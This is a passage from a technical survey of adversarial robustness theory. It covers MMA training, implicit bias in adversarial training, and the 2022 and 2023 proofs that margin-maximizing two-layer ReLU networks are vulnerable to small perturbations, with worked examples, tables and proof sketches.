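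These attacks are weak by later standards, and the thresholds are hard to interpret as distances. On MNIST, the threshold γ was 200 or 1,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 28 apart in ℓ2, so an accurate ℓ2 estimate could never reach either value. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) judged that first-order methods had "not achieved strong robustness so far", because distances estimated from information at x alone are often inaccurate.

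### MMA training: lowering the loss at the boundary

MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. The method, which its developers published in final form in 2020, searches for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that brings x to the boundary, so that the score at x + δ* is zero. Suppose that a small change in θ raises the score at that point by s. An attacker now has to go further. Near the boundary the score falls by at most ‖∇ₓ f(θ; x + δ*)‖* per unit of distance, so the extra distance is s divided by this slope. Hence

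∇_θ (distance) = ∇_θ [y·f(θ; x + δ*)] / ‖∇ₓ f(θ; x + δ*)‖*,

with δ* held fixed on the right. To increase the distance, one finds δ* and takes a gradient step that lowers the loss at x + δ*.

Ding and colleagues prove that the two gradients are proportional if δ* is unique, the loss and the norm are smooth near it, and a technical condition holds. For ReLU networks they show a weaker result, that some direction in parameter space lowers the loss at δ* and that moving a suitable distance along it increases the margin.

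With its denominator held constant, the update of Elsayed and colleagues has the same form but uses x instead of x + δ*. For a linear classifier w·x and ℓ2 distance, the exact gradient is y(x + δ*)/‖w‖, while the simplified update is yx/‖w‖. The two differ by a multiple of w, which lengthens the weight vector without moving the boundary.

The same holds for any homogeneous network. By Euler's identity,

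θ·∇_θ f(θ; x + δ*) = L·f(θ; x + δ*) = 0,

because the output is zero on the boundary. A gradient step on the loss at the boundary is perpendicular to θ, so to first order it changes only the direction of the parameters. At the original example the score is positive, and scaling up the parameters always lowers the loss. Moving the training point to the boundary removes that option.

### How a fixed radius differs

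Standard adversarial training uses the same radius ε for every example and lowers the loss at the worst perturbation of that size. When ε equals an example's distance to the boundary, this is the same as the MMA step. For other values of ε, it may not increase that distance. Suppose perturbing an example by length r in the attacked direction gives it a score of 1 − r, so its distance to the boundary is 1. At ε = 2, the score is −1. An update could raise this score to −0.5, which lowers the adversarial loss, but also move the zero crossing from r = 1 to r = 0.8, which makes the example easier to attack.

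According to Ding and colleagues, adversarial training with perturbation radius ε increases a lower bound on an example's distance to the decision boundary if ε is smaller than that distance. If ε is larger, training increases an upper bound instead, so the distance may not increase. They therefore expected large radii to cause problems early in training, when most examples lie close to the boundary.

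Their algorithm gives each example its own radius. For every correctly classified image in a batch, it runs projected gradient descent with the radius stored from the previous pass, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the score is zero. If that point is closer than a threshold d_max, the algorithm adds the image at that point to the batch. Misclassified images contribute their ordinary loss. Because the method relies on an attack, it uses an upper estimate of the distance.

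Training only on boundary points made the loss so flat around the images that good perturbations were hard for the attack to find. Ding and colleagues therefore gave the loss on the unmodified images a coefficient of one third. This reintroduces the incentive to enlarge the network's weights.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Each image was tested against 320 attacks, ten computed on each of 32 models, and counted as robust only if every attack failed. The radii and thresholds are in units of 1/255.

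| Training | Accuracy without attack | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed radius 16 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed radius 24 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Radius growing to 24 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
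| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

With a fixed radius of 24, the network did little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Increasing the radius gradually over the first 50 passes prevented this failure, as expected from the argument about bounds. MMA was much less sensitive to its threshold. Even a threshold of 32/255, which no model came close to satisfying, reduced accuracy only slightly. But TRADES was clearly better than MMA at 8/255 and only slightly worse at 16/255.

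On MNIST, MMA's advantage depended on the norm. For ℓ∞, training with a gradually growing radius worked so well that MMA added nothing. For ℓ2, raising MMA's d_max from 2 to 6 increased the mean distance found by the Carlini and Wagner attack from 2.15 to 2.76, while accuracy without attack fell from 99.3% to 97.7%. Training at a fixed radius of 4 gave a mean distance of 2.53 and 91.8% accuracy without attack. But at a perturbation size of 3, the best fixed-radius models kept 44.5% accuracy, compared with about 40% for MMA.

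MMA maximizes the average distance over the training set, with each distance capped at d_max, whereas the input margin is the minimum distance, which can be much smaller. Ding and colleagues describe a way to train for the minimum but leave it to later work. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, they used a fast attack to track the distances of 500 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of these distances were below 0.05 with a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA, so the minimum was close to zero under both methods.

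Later work still combined distance estimates with control of the Lipschitz constant, but adversarial training remained the usual way to make networks robust. In June 2024 Tsilivis and colleagues wrote that progress in adversarial training had stagnated on standard benchmarks and that further gains came mainly from extreme amounts of synthetic training data. They also noted that the error on attacked test images typically rises again late in training, while the error on attacked training images keeps falling.

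### Adversarial training still minimizes the parameter norm

Replacing the training inputs with attacked ones does not remove the implicit bias. Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for homogeneous networks gradient flow again leads to a KKT point of a max-margin problem, now with constraints on the attacked examples. In the form in which Tsilivis and colleagues restate the theorem, the two problems are:

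| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize | ½‖θ‖² | ½‖θ‖² |
| Subject to, for every example i | yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 | yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |

The theorem assumes that the adversarial loss goes to zero and that the worst perturbation stays the same when one rescales the parameters. Homogeneity makes the second assumption natural, because rescaling multiplies all the scores in the ball by the same factor and the lowest point stays in the same place. Define the worst-case score as

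gᵢ(θ) = min { yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

It is then also homogeneous of order L, so Lyu and Li's proof carries over to it, given suitable regularity.

Any θ that satisfies the adversarial constraints has a positive score throughout the ball of radius ε around each training example, so its input margin is greater than ε. The assumption about the loss already implies this, because every gᵢ eventually becomes positive if the adversarial loss goes to zero. The CIFAR-10 networks above did not reach that stage, and many of their training images ended up close to the boundary.

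By the theorem, training also favours a small parameter norm among networks that satisfy the constraints. When the smallest worst-case score is 1, the Lipschitz bound gives an input margin of at least ε + 1/K. A small norm limits K, so it guarantees a margin above ε, but the extra 1/K can be tiny, as the Lipschitz guarantee was for Lyu and Li's MNIST network. The objective doesn't favour a boundary halfway between the classes over one just outside the balls if the latter needs a smaller norm.

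Lv and Zhu also cover training with attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, but the guarantee may fail if the attack misses the worst perturbation.

A linear classifier shows how little robustness training at a given attack radius may add. Suppose x = (10, 1, …, 1), with ten thousand ones, has label +1 and −x has label −1. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size ε below 10, the minimum-norm solution has weights proportional to max(0, xⱼ − ε). Tsilivis and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to this global solution in the linear case.

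| Training radius ε (ℓ∞) | ℓ∞ input margin after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 10 |

The largest possible ℓ∞ margin is 10. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.9 guarantees a margin of 0.9 and achieves 1.08. The ten thousand weak coordinates drop out only when the radius reaches 1, and the margin then jumps to 10. Tsilivis and colleagues explain this with an equivalent problem that minimizes ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ under the ordinary constraints, where λ grows with the radius ε. The attack adds the ℓ₁ norm, which matters for ℓ∞ robustness, but the Euclidean norm remains in the objective.

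For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε lowers every example's score by ε‖w‖₂, so the direction of w that maximizes the smallest score relative to ‖w‖₂ is the same for every ε. This agrees with Lv and Zhu's result that, under adversarial training, the overall weight vector of a deep linear network converges to the max-margin direction of the original data. That direction already gives the largest ℓ2 input margin possible for a linear classifier.

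Changing the architecture can increase the input margin more than increasing the training radius does. Tsilivis and colleagues show that a diagonal linear network is still biased toward a small ‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞ attacks. In the example, its optimal solution would have an input margin of 10 at every training radius below 10, including zero. They prove convergence only to a KKT point, but expect that global optimality can be proved.

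## 2022: proof that margin maximization can produce non-robust networks

The Lipschitz bound leaves a wide range of possible input margins for a network with a large parameter margin. In 2022, Vardi and colleagues proved that on some data sets, every KKT point of the margin maximization problem has an input margin far below the largest possible, although other networks come close to that maximum.

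Earlier theory had explained adversarial examples in ReLU networks only for random weights. Daniely and Shacham showed in 2020 that random networks have small adversarial perturbations if each layer is much narrower than the one before it, and two 2021 papers removed most of that restriction. Training changes the weights, so these results do not carry over to trained networks. The 2022 proof instead starts from the KKT conditions, which hold in the limit of training.

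### Three networks for the same data

Take 100 training inputs in 100 dimensions. Input xᵢ has the value √d = 10 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 examples have label +1 and the other 50 have label −1. Vardi and colleagues use such data, for any even d, to compare two networks. Adding a third shows where maximizing the parameter margin leads. With x[j] for coordinate j of an input x, the networks are:

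- A, one neuron per example with a threshold: f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ σ(0.2·x[j] − 1)
- B, one neuron per example without a threshold: f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ σ(0.1·x[j])
- C, one neuron per class: f(x) = σ(0.1·(x[1] + … + x[50])) − σ(0.1·(x[51] + … + x[100]))

All three networks give every training example a score of exactly 1. B is the KKT point described above for 100 orthogonal inputs. The incoming weights in C point along the sum of each class's inputs.

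**Parameter margins.** At a KKT point, each neuron is balanced, meaning that (w, b) and v have equal norms. Rescaling a neuron to balance it gives it a squared norm of 2|v|·‖(w, b)‖. The output weights above are all 1 or −1, so this squared norm depends only on the length of (w, b).

- In A this length is √(0.2² + 1²) = 1.02. A hundred neurons have a squared norm of 204, and the parameter margin is 1/204 = 0.0049.
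- In B the length is 0.1, the squared norm is 100·0.2 = 20, and the parameter margin is 0.05.
- In C each neuron has 50 weights of 0.1, so the length is 0.1·√50 = 0.707. Two neurons have a squared norm of 2.83, and the parameter margin is 0.354.

For a training input with label +1, such as x₁, network A's output stays positive if every coordinate changes by less than 5. In that case x[1] stays above 5 and the other coordinates stay below 5, so only the first neuron remains active. Lowering x[1] by 5 brings the output to zero. That perturbation changes one coordinate, so it has size 5 in every norm.

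In network B, lowering x[1] by 1 reduces the output by 0.1. Raising any of the 50 coordinates that belong to the other class by 1 has the same effect, because their neurons are exactly at their thresholds. The attacker needs a total shift of 10 and can spread it over these 51 coordinates. Spreading it evenly gives an ℓ2 size of 10/√51 = 1.40 and an ℓ∞ size of 10/51 = 0.196. The ℓ1 size is 10 however the attacker divides the shift.

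In network C, lowering any of the first 50 coordinates also helps the attacker, since they all feed the same active neuron. The attacker can spread the shift of 10 over all 100 coordinates, so the perturbation has size 10/√100 = 1 in ℓ2, 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 10 in ℓ1.

By symmetry the distances are the same for every example, so they are also the input margins:

| Network | Parameter margin | ℓ2 input margin | ℓ∞ input margin | ℓ1 input margin |
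|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0049 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.196 | 10 |
| C | 0.354 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Largest possible on these data | | 7.07 | 5 | 10 |

From A to C, the parameter margin rises by a factor of 72, while the ℓ2 input margin falls by a factor of 5 and the ℓ∞ input margin by a factor of 50. The Lipschitz bound holds for all three networks and guarantees ℓ2 margins of at least 0.0098, 0.1 and 0.71, so the guaranteed margin grows even though the actual ℓ2 margin shrinks.

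Network A's thresholds make it robust, but they also increase its parameter norm and so reduce its parameter margin. The bias of −1 accounts for 96% of the squared length of (w, b). Even if biases did not count towards the norm, A's parameter margin would be 0.025, half that of B, because a neuron with a threshold needs twice the incoming weight to reach the same output.

### The ℓ1 norm reverses the ranking

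Against ℓ1 perturbations, B and C have the largest possible input margin, and A has half of that. B and C are vulnerable in the other norms to changes spread over many coordinates, but spreading a change gives an ℓ1 attacker no advantage.

Two details of the example produce this reversal. The first is that A outputs zero throughout a region between the classes, and the definition of the input margin counts zero as an error. If the attacker had to make the output negative, lowering x[1] by 5 would not be enough, and some coordinate of the other class would also have to rise above 5. The ℓ1 distance would then be 10 for all three networks, and A's ℓ2 distance would rise to 7.07.

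The second is that each input has a single non-zero coordinate. Rotating all the inputs and weights together preserves the parameter margins and the ℓ2 distances but not the ℓ1 distances. The rows of a 100 × 100 Hadamard matrix are mutually orthogonal vectors of length 10 whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. With these rows as the training inputs, A's incoming weights are all 0.02 or −0.02, and an ℓ1 perturbation smaller than 50 cannot switch any neuron on or off, so A's ℓ1 margin is 50. For C, the ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 still works, and its ℓ1 size is at most √100 = 10. On these inputs, which have no zero coordinates, A is therefore more robust than C in ℓ1 too.

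### Network C is the global optimum without biases

Gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point, so one might blame the poor robustness on training that stops short of the largest parameter margin. For these data a short proof rules that out. Suppose all biases are fixed at zero, and let f be any two-layer network that gives every example a score of at least 1. On the positive examples only neurons with vⱼ > 0 can raise the output, so

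f(xᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ vⱼ σ(10·wⱼ[i]), summed over the neurons with vⱼ > 0.

Adding this up over the 50 positive examples gives a sum of 50 coordinates of each wⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 50 coordinates of a vector is at most √50 times its length. Hence

50 ≤ 10·√50·Σⱼ vⱼ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ 5·√50·Σⱼ (vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²).

The neurons with positive output weights therefore have a total squared norm of at least 10/√50 = √2. The same argument applied to the negative examples gives the same bound for the neurons with negative output weights, so the whole network has a squared norm of at least 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which is C's squared norm.

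Both inequalities are equalities only if each neuron is balanced and points along the sum of its class's inputs. An optimal network may split C's two neurons into several parallel ones, but it must compute the same function as C. So every network with the largest parameter margin on these data has an ℓ2 input margin of 1.

B is a KKT point of the problem without biases, but not a local optimum. Giving the first neuron a small weight ε on the second coordinate adds only ε² to the squared norm, but it raises the output at x₂ in proportion to ε. The second neuron can then shrink by an amount proportional to ε, which lowers the total norm when ε is small. Moving from B to the optimum lowers the ℓ2 input margin from 1.40 to 1, whereas in the two-input example that Vardi and colleagues gave in 2021, moving from a KKT point that was not a local optimum to the optimum made the network more robust.

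Training the biases does not improve robustness. With biases, a network can have a larger parameter margin than C. One such network again has one neuron per class, with weights of 0.075 on the coordinates of its own class and −0.025 on those of the other class, and a bias of 0.25. Its parameter margin is 0.408, but its ℓ2 input margin is still 1.

### What training finds on orthogonal data

Whether gradient descent reaches C depends on the width and the initialization. The closest result is for regression. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) studies gradient flow from very small initial weights on orthogonal inputs. The neurons first turn towards a few directions while their weights are still tiny. Neurons aligned with the label-weighted sum of the positively labelled inputs then grow until they fit the positive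 labels, and those aligned with the corresponding negative sum grow to fit the negative labels. As the initial weights approach zero, the learned network approaches the smallest-norm network that fits the labels, which is equivalent to a network with two neurons. For labels of 1 and −1, this network has the form of C.

The theorem does not strictly cover the example. It uses the squared loss and excludes exactly balanced labels, so the example would need a split such as 51 to 49. It also requires that at initialization some neuron with a positive output weight is active on all the positive inputs. A random neuron is active on 51 orthogonal inputs with probability 2⁻⁵¹, so the network would need on the order of 10¹⁵ neurons to be likely to contain one. With fewer neurons, Boursier and colleagues still expect the loss to go to zero, but they expect the neurons to point in more than two directions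 and the norm to be above the minimum.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) analyses gradient descent with the logistic loss and finite step sizes, for a network with fixed output weights and no biases. It describes the outcome by the stable rank of each class's weight matrix, which is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The stable rank would be 1 for a network like C, whose neurons for one class are all parallel, and 50 for one like B. The paper proves that on fully orthogonal data the stable rank converges to about 2.

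The value 2 has a simple explanation. Each neuron stays active only on the inputs of its class that activated it at the start, a random half of them, and its weight vector points along their sum. If many neurons train this way on the example's 100 inputs, the network has an ℓ2 input margin of about 1.26, between those of B and C. This calculation is idealized, since it treats all other neurons as exactly at their thresholds. It suggests that a network of ordinary width would be about as fragile as the global optimum.

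### A robust network exists for nearly orthogonal data

The general result concerns m training inputs on the sphere of radius √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two different inputs. This inner product is 0 for orthogonal inputs and would be d for identical ones.

Vardi and colleagues first generalize network A. Suppose p ≤ κd for some constant κ below 1. They give each example its own neuron, with

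vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 2xⱼ / ((1 − κ)d), bⱼ = −(1 + κ)/(1 − κ).

The input to neuron j is then exactly 1 at its own example and at most −1 at every other example. The incoming weights have length 2/((1 − κ)√d), so a perturbation of length (1 − κ)√d/4 changes each of these values by at most 1/2. The neuron for the perturbed example stays active, the others stay inactive, and the label does not change. The ℓ2 input margin is therefore greater than (1 − κ)√d/4. No network can have an input margin larger than order √d on this sphere.

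The construction needs at least as many neurons as examples, but the condition on the data is mild. For polynomially many points drawn uniformly from the sphere, all inner products are below d/2, and even below √d·log d, with high probability. So robust two-layer networks exist for random data in high dimension.

### The theorem

The second theorem needs a stricter condition. Each class must contain at least a fraction c of the examples, and their number must satisfy

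m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Let θ be any KKT point of the max-margin problem for a two-layer ReLU network with hidden biases. Then there is a vector

z = η·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ with η > 0 and ‖z‖ = O(√d/(c√m))

such that f(xᵢ − z) ≤ −1 for every example with label +1 and f(xᵢ + z) ≥ 1 for every example with label −1. For balanced classes the size of z is of order √(d/m), while the robust network's margin is of order √d. The more examples there are, within the permitted range, the less robust the trained network is.

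Network C has an ℓ2 input margin of exactly √(d/m) when the m inputs are orthogonal and the classes are balanced, which confirms the rate. The example with m = d = 100 does not meet the condition, which allows at most 33 orthogonal inputs in 100 dimensions. Keeping only 16 inputs of each class satisfies it, and the ℓ2 input margins are then 5 for A, 2.43 for B and 1.77 for C. The ranking is therefore the same when the condition holds.

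Vardi and colleagues give two cases for large d. If m is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, the perturbation's length is bounded regardless of d. If the inputs are random, the largest inner product is of order √d·log d, so m can be at most of order √d/log d. The perturbation's length then grows like d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, still much slower than √d.

The constants matter in moderate dimensions. The proof ends with the bound ‖z‖ ≤ 18√2·√d/(c√m). For orthogonal inputs, balanced classes and m = d/3, this bound equals 88, which exceeds the largest possible input margin, √(d/2), until d is above 15,000. A sharper expression in the proof gives about 8.7 in the same case. So for d = 10,000, any network at a KKT point misclassifies all of the roughly 3,300 training examples after a perturbation of length 8.7. The version of A for this dimension has an input margin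 of 50, and the largest possible margin is 71.

The theorem does not depend on the network's width or initialization. The same z works, up to sign, for every training example and every two-layer network that gradient flow can converge to, because it depends only on the data. An attacker who has the training set could compute its direction without seeing the network. Vardi and colleagues connect this with two observations from practice, that a perturbation computed for one network often fools others and that universal perturbations exist. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible vectors that caused deep networks to misclassify most natural images. z is not universal in quite this sense because it needs a different sign for each class. Adding −z to every input causes the network to misclassify the positive examples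 but leaves the negative ones correctly classified.

### The proof in three steps

At a KKT point, each neuron's weights and bias are sums over the training examples, with multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and activation indicators sᵢⱼ. The input to neuron j at a training example x_r is therefore

wⱼ·x_r + bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ (xᵢ·x_r + 1).

The factor in brackets is d + 1 for i = r and at most p + 1 in absolute value for every other i. By the condition on m, m(p + 1) is at most a third of d + 1. So if the examples' coefficients are of similar size, an example's own term outweighs the cross terms from all the others combined.

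This formula excludes network A. If x₁ is the only example that contributes to a neuron with a positive output weight, the neuron's bias is v₁λ₁, which is positive. A KKT point therefore cannot have a neuron that points along one positive example and has a negative bias.

To measure how strongly example i is represented, let Pᵢ = λᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ² sᵢⱼ, summed over the neurons with vⱼ > 0, and let Nᵢ be the same expression summed over the neurons with vⱼ < 0.

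**Step 1: every training example has a score of exactly 1.** Let α be the largest of all the Pᵢ and Nᵢ, and suppose it is P_r (the other case is symmetric). Neurons with positive output weights subtract the inputs of negative examples. If x_r had label −1, such a neuron could be active on it only if the cross terms outweighed its own term. Summing over these neurons would give

(d + 1)·α ≤ m(p + 1)·α ≤ (d + 1)·α/3,

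which is impossible for positive α. So x_r has label +1. Its multiplier is positive, so its score is exactly 1. Its own terms in the neurons with positive output weights contribute (d + 1)α to that score. The cross terms there take away at most m(p + 1)α, and the neurons with negative output weights take away at most the same amount. Hence 1 ≥ (d + 1)α/3, or α ≤ 3/(d + 1).

Now suppose some example had a score above 1. Its multiplier would be zero by the KKT conditions, so its score would consist only of cross terms. These add up to at most m(p + 1)α, which is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 1.

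Kou and colleagues proved directly for gradient descent a similar result that, on nearly orthogonal data, the scores of all training examples, divided by the norm of the weights, approach each other. Their ReLU theorem does not assume or establish that the network converges to a KKT point.

**Step 2. The positive neurons do not counteract the attack.** Let u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the direction of z. The inner product of u with any yᵢxᵢ is at least d − mp, because the example itself contributes d and the others contribute at least −mp in total. The condition makes this bound positive. If a neuron has a positive output weight, its weight vector is a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with non-negative coefficients, so moving against u never raises its input. If the output weight is negative, the coefficients are non-positive, and moving against u never lowers the input. For x with label +1, the positive part of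 f(x − ηu) therefore cannot increase as η grows.

**Step 3: the negative neurons lower the output by at least 2.** Some of these neurons may be inactive at x, and raising their inputs has no effect until they reach their thresholds. Those thresholds are close. When neuron j is inactive at x, the example's own term is missing from the formula, and the cross terms alone cannot push the input below

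−(p + 1)·|vⱼ|·Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢⱼ.

Subtracting ηu from the network's input raises the input to each of these neurons j by at least η(d − mp)·|vⱼ|·Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢⱼ, so η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp) is enough to bring them all to their thresholds.

From there on, each further multiple η₂ lowers the output by at least η₂(d − mp)·S, where S is the sum of all the Nᵢ. This sum cannot be small, because the negative examples also need scores of 1, and only these neurons can provide them. For each negative example,

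1 ≤ (d + 1)·Nᵢ + (p + 1)·S.

Summing this bound over at least cm negative examples gives S ≥ (6/7)·cm/(d + 1) if c ≤ 1/2. Choosing η₂ = (7/3)·(d + 1)/(cm(d − mp)) makes the total drop at least 2, enough to go from 1 to −1.

Both η₁ and η₂ are at most of order 1/(cm), and u has length of order √(md) because it is a sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d. The length of z is therefore at most of order √d/(c√m). It shrinks as m grows because the length of u grows only as √m, while the multiple of u that the attacker needs falls as 1/m, since every example of the other class adds to the effect.

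In network A, the attack stalls at the start of step 3. The inactive neurons are at −1 at a training input, and moving along z reaches their thresholds only when every coordinate has changed by 5. In 100 dimensions, this change has an ℓ2 length of 50, five times that of the inputs.

### Experiments with more data than the theorem allows

Vardi and colleagues tested the attack on random data. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and assigned random labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels. The input dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, and the number of samples was d^0.5, d^0.8, d, d^1.2 or d^1.5, up to about 31,600. Each network had 1,000 hidden neurons. They trained with the exponential loss and batches of 5,000, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

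Since training never quite reaches a KKT point, they counted a sample as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the lowest. The theorem's perturbation direction is built from these samples, and they looked for the smallest perturbation in that direction that changed the labels of all of them at once.

In every setting, the perturbation was far smaller than √d. With d^0.5 samples, all of the samples were on the margin, and with more samples, at least 92% were. So a single small vector, added or subtracted according to the label, flipped the network's predictions on nearly the whole training set. In a second experiment with d samples, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the size of the perturbation.

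These runs are further outside the theorem's conditions than their sample sizes suggest. Vardi and colleagues treat d^0.5 examples as covered by the theorem for random data. But among 32 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the largest inner product is typically about 100, and the theorem's condition then allows only three examples. The effect thus appears in much lower dimensions than those in which the proof would guarantee it.

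Two features of the experiments weaken the contrast with robust networks. The existence theorem requires as many neurons as examples, but the runs with d^1.2 and d^1.5 samples had up to 31,600 examples and only 1,000 neurons, so it is unclear whether a much more robust network of that size exists. The runs with at most d samples meet the requirement. Comparing the perturbations with √d also makes the gap look larger. For 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, √d is about 32, but half the distance between the closest opposite examples is only about 21, and the robust construction guarantees a margin of about 6.7. The plotted perturbation sizes are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, because the perturbations follow one direction for all samples.

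### Where the theorem stops

The condition on the inner products excludes most ordinary data. Even with two examples, one of each class, it requires a cosine of at most about 1/6 between them. Two images of the same kind of object usually have a much larger cosine. The condition also rules out any data set with more than (d + 1)/3 examples, so for images of 28 by 28 pixels the limit is 261 examples, however different they are.

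Some restriction of this kind is necessary, since the conclusion is false for other data. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a two-neuron network trained on opposite rather than orthogonal inputs, and every KKT point of that network has the largest possible input margin. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit on the number of examples can be relaxed considerably, because it is in the proof for technical reasons and the effect appears in experiments without it. They also think the inputs need only have roughly equal length, rather than lie on a sphere.

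A corollary replaces the size of the data set with the number of examples on the margin, which are those with a score of exactly 1. Only these examples appear in the formulas for the weights, so steps 2 and 3 apply to them unchanged if they lie on the sphere, have small enough inner products and include a fraction c of each class. The rest of the data set can be any size and can contain clusters. The perturbation z is a sum over the margin examples only, and the corollary guarantees only that it flips those examples. This is enough to make the input margin small, because the input margin is a minimum over the training set.

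The corollary's assumption concerns the trained network, so nobody can check it from the data before training. The corollary also does not explain the experiments with many samples. When 92% of d^1.2 random samples are on the margin, their number exceeds the dimension d, but the corollary allows at most d/3.

The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and only perturbations of the training examples. Vardi and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve on training data than on new data, so a negative result on training data is stronger. A proof for new inputs requires assumptions about their distribution, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) assumes that the data form clusters.

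## 2023: clustered data and data on a subspace

The 2022 theorem on nearly orthogonal inputs covers only perturbations of the training examples, and its condition holds only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro, 2023) removes both limits by requiring clusters, rather than individual examples, to be nearly orthogonal. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Networks trained on such data are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, but for a different reason, and the vulnerability decreases as training continues.

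### The cluster model

Each example comes from one of k clusters, chosen at random. Cluster j has a mean μⱼ of length √d and a fixed label, and the input is μⱼ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. At σ = 1 the noise is about as long as the mean, so two examples from the same cluster have a cosine similarity of about 1/2. Examples from different clusters have a cosine similarity near 0.

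Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different means, and let Δ = 4σ√d·ln d, which bounds the effect of the noise on inner products. Frei and colleagues assume that

k(p + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of clusters can grow like √d if the means are random points on the sphere and σ = 1, and like d if the means are exactly orthogonal and σ = 1/√d.

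The training set needs n ≥ k ln²d examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability. It also has an upper limit, which grows faster than any power of d. For orthogonal means, σ = 1/√d and a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the conditions work out as follows:

| Input dimension | Clusters allowed | Training examples allowed | Most orthogonal inputs the 2022 theorem allows |
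|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2 | 89 to 2,200 | 261 |
| 3,072 | 9 | 581 to 330,000 | 1,024 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 2,206 to 54 million | 3,333 |

The upper limit on n is unusual in a result about test error. With exponentially many examples, a few would fall near the mean of a cluster with the other label. A network that fits every training example would then have to fit labels that are effectively wrong, and the proof does not cover that case.

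### Accurate on new data and still fragile

The first theorem shows that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point of the max-margin problem for a two-layer ReLU network classifies new examples almost perfectly. For the ranges in the last row of the table, its bound on the test error is below 10⁻¹⁰. No method could do this with much less data, because it must see at least one example from each cluster to learn that cluster's label. The result does not depend on the network's width, so a network with far more parameters than examples does not overfit in this setting.

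The second theorem concerns the same KKT points. Suppose each label belongs to at least a fraction c of the clusters. Then there is a vector

z = η·Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ with η > 0 and ‖z‖ = O(√(d/(c²k)))

such that subtracting z from a new example with label +1, or adding it to one with label −1, changes the prediction with probability close to 1. With balanced labels the size is of order √(d/k). For random means, σ = 1 and k of order √d, it grows like d^(1/4), up to logarithms.

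Other networks do much better on the same data. Frei and colleagues use a construction like the robust network of 2022, but with one neuron per cluster instead of one per example:

vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 4μⱼ/d, bⱼ = −2.

At the centre of a cluster, the neuron for that cluster receives 4 − 2 = 2 and the others receive about −2. Noise changes these values slightly, but for large d the first stays above 1 and the others stay below −1 on nearly all new examples. The prediction therefore stays the same under any perturbation of length √d/8, and √d is again the largest possible order.

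A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also more robust than the trained network. When σ = 1/√d, it is as accurate as the network, but changing the classifier's prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

### Why many small shifts add up

Frei and colleagues explain the gap with a linear predictor, f(x) = (1/d)·Σⱼ yⱼ μⱼ·x. When the cluster means are orthogonal, it gives each cluster centre a score of 1 and its gradient has length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) from each centre, which is 20 for d = 10,000 and k = 25. In the robust network, the boundary is √d/2 = 50 from each centre, because only one neuron is active there and only a shift along that cluster's mean matters. An attacker can shift the input slightly along all 25 means, and each shift lowers the linear predictor's score.

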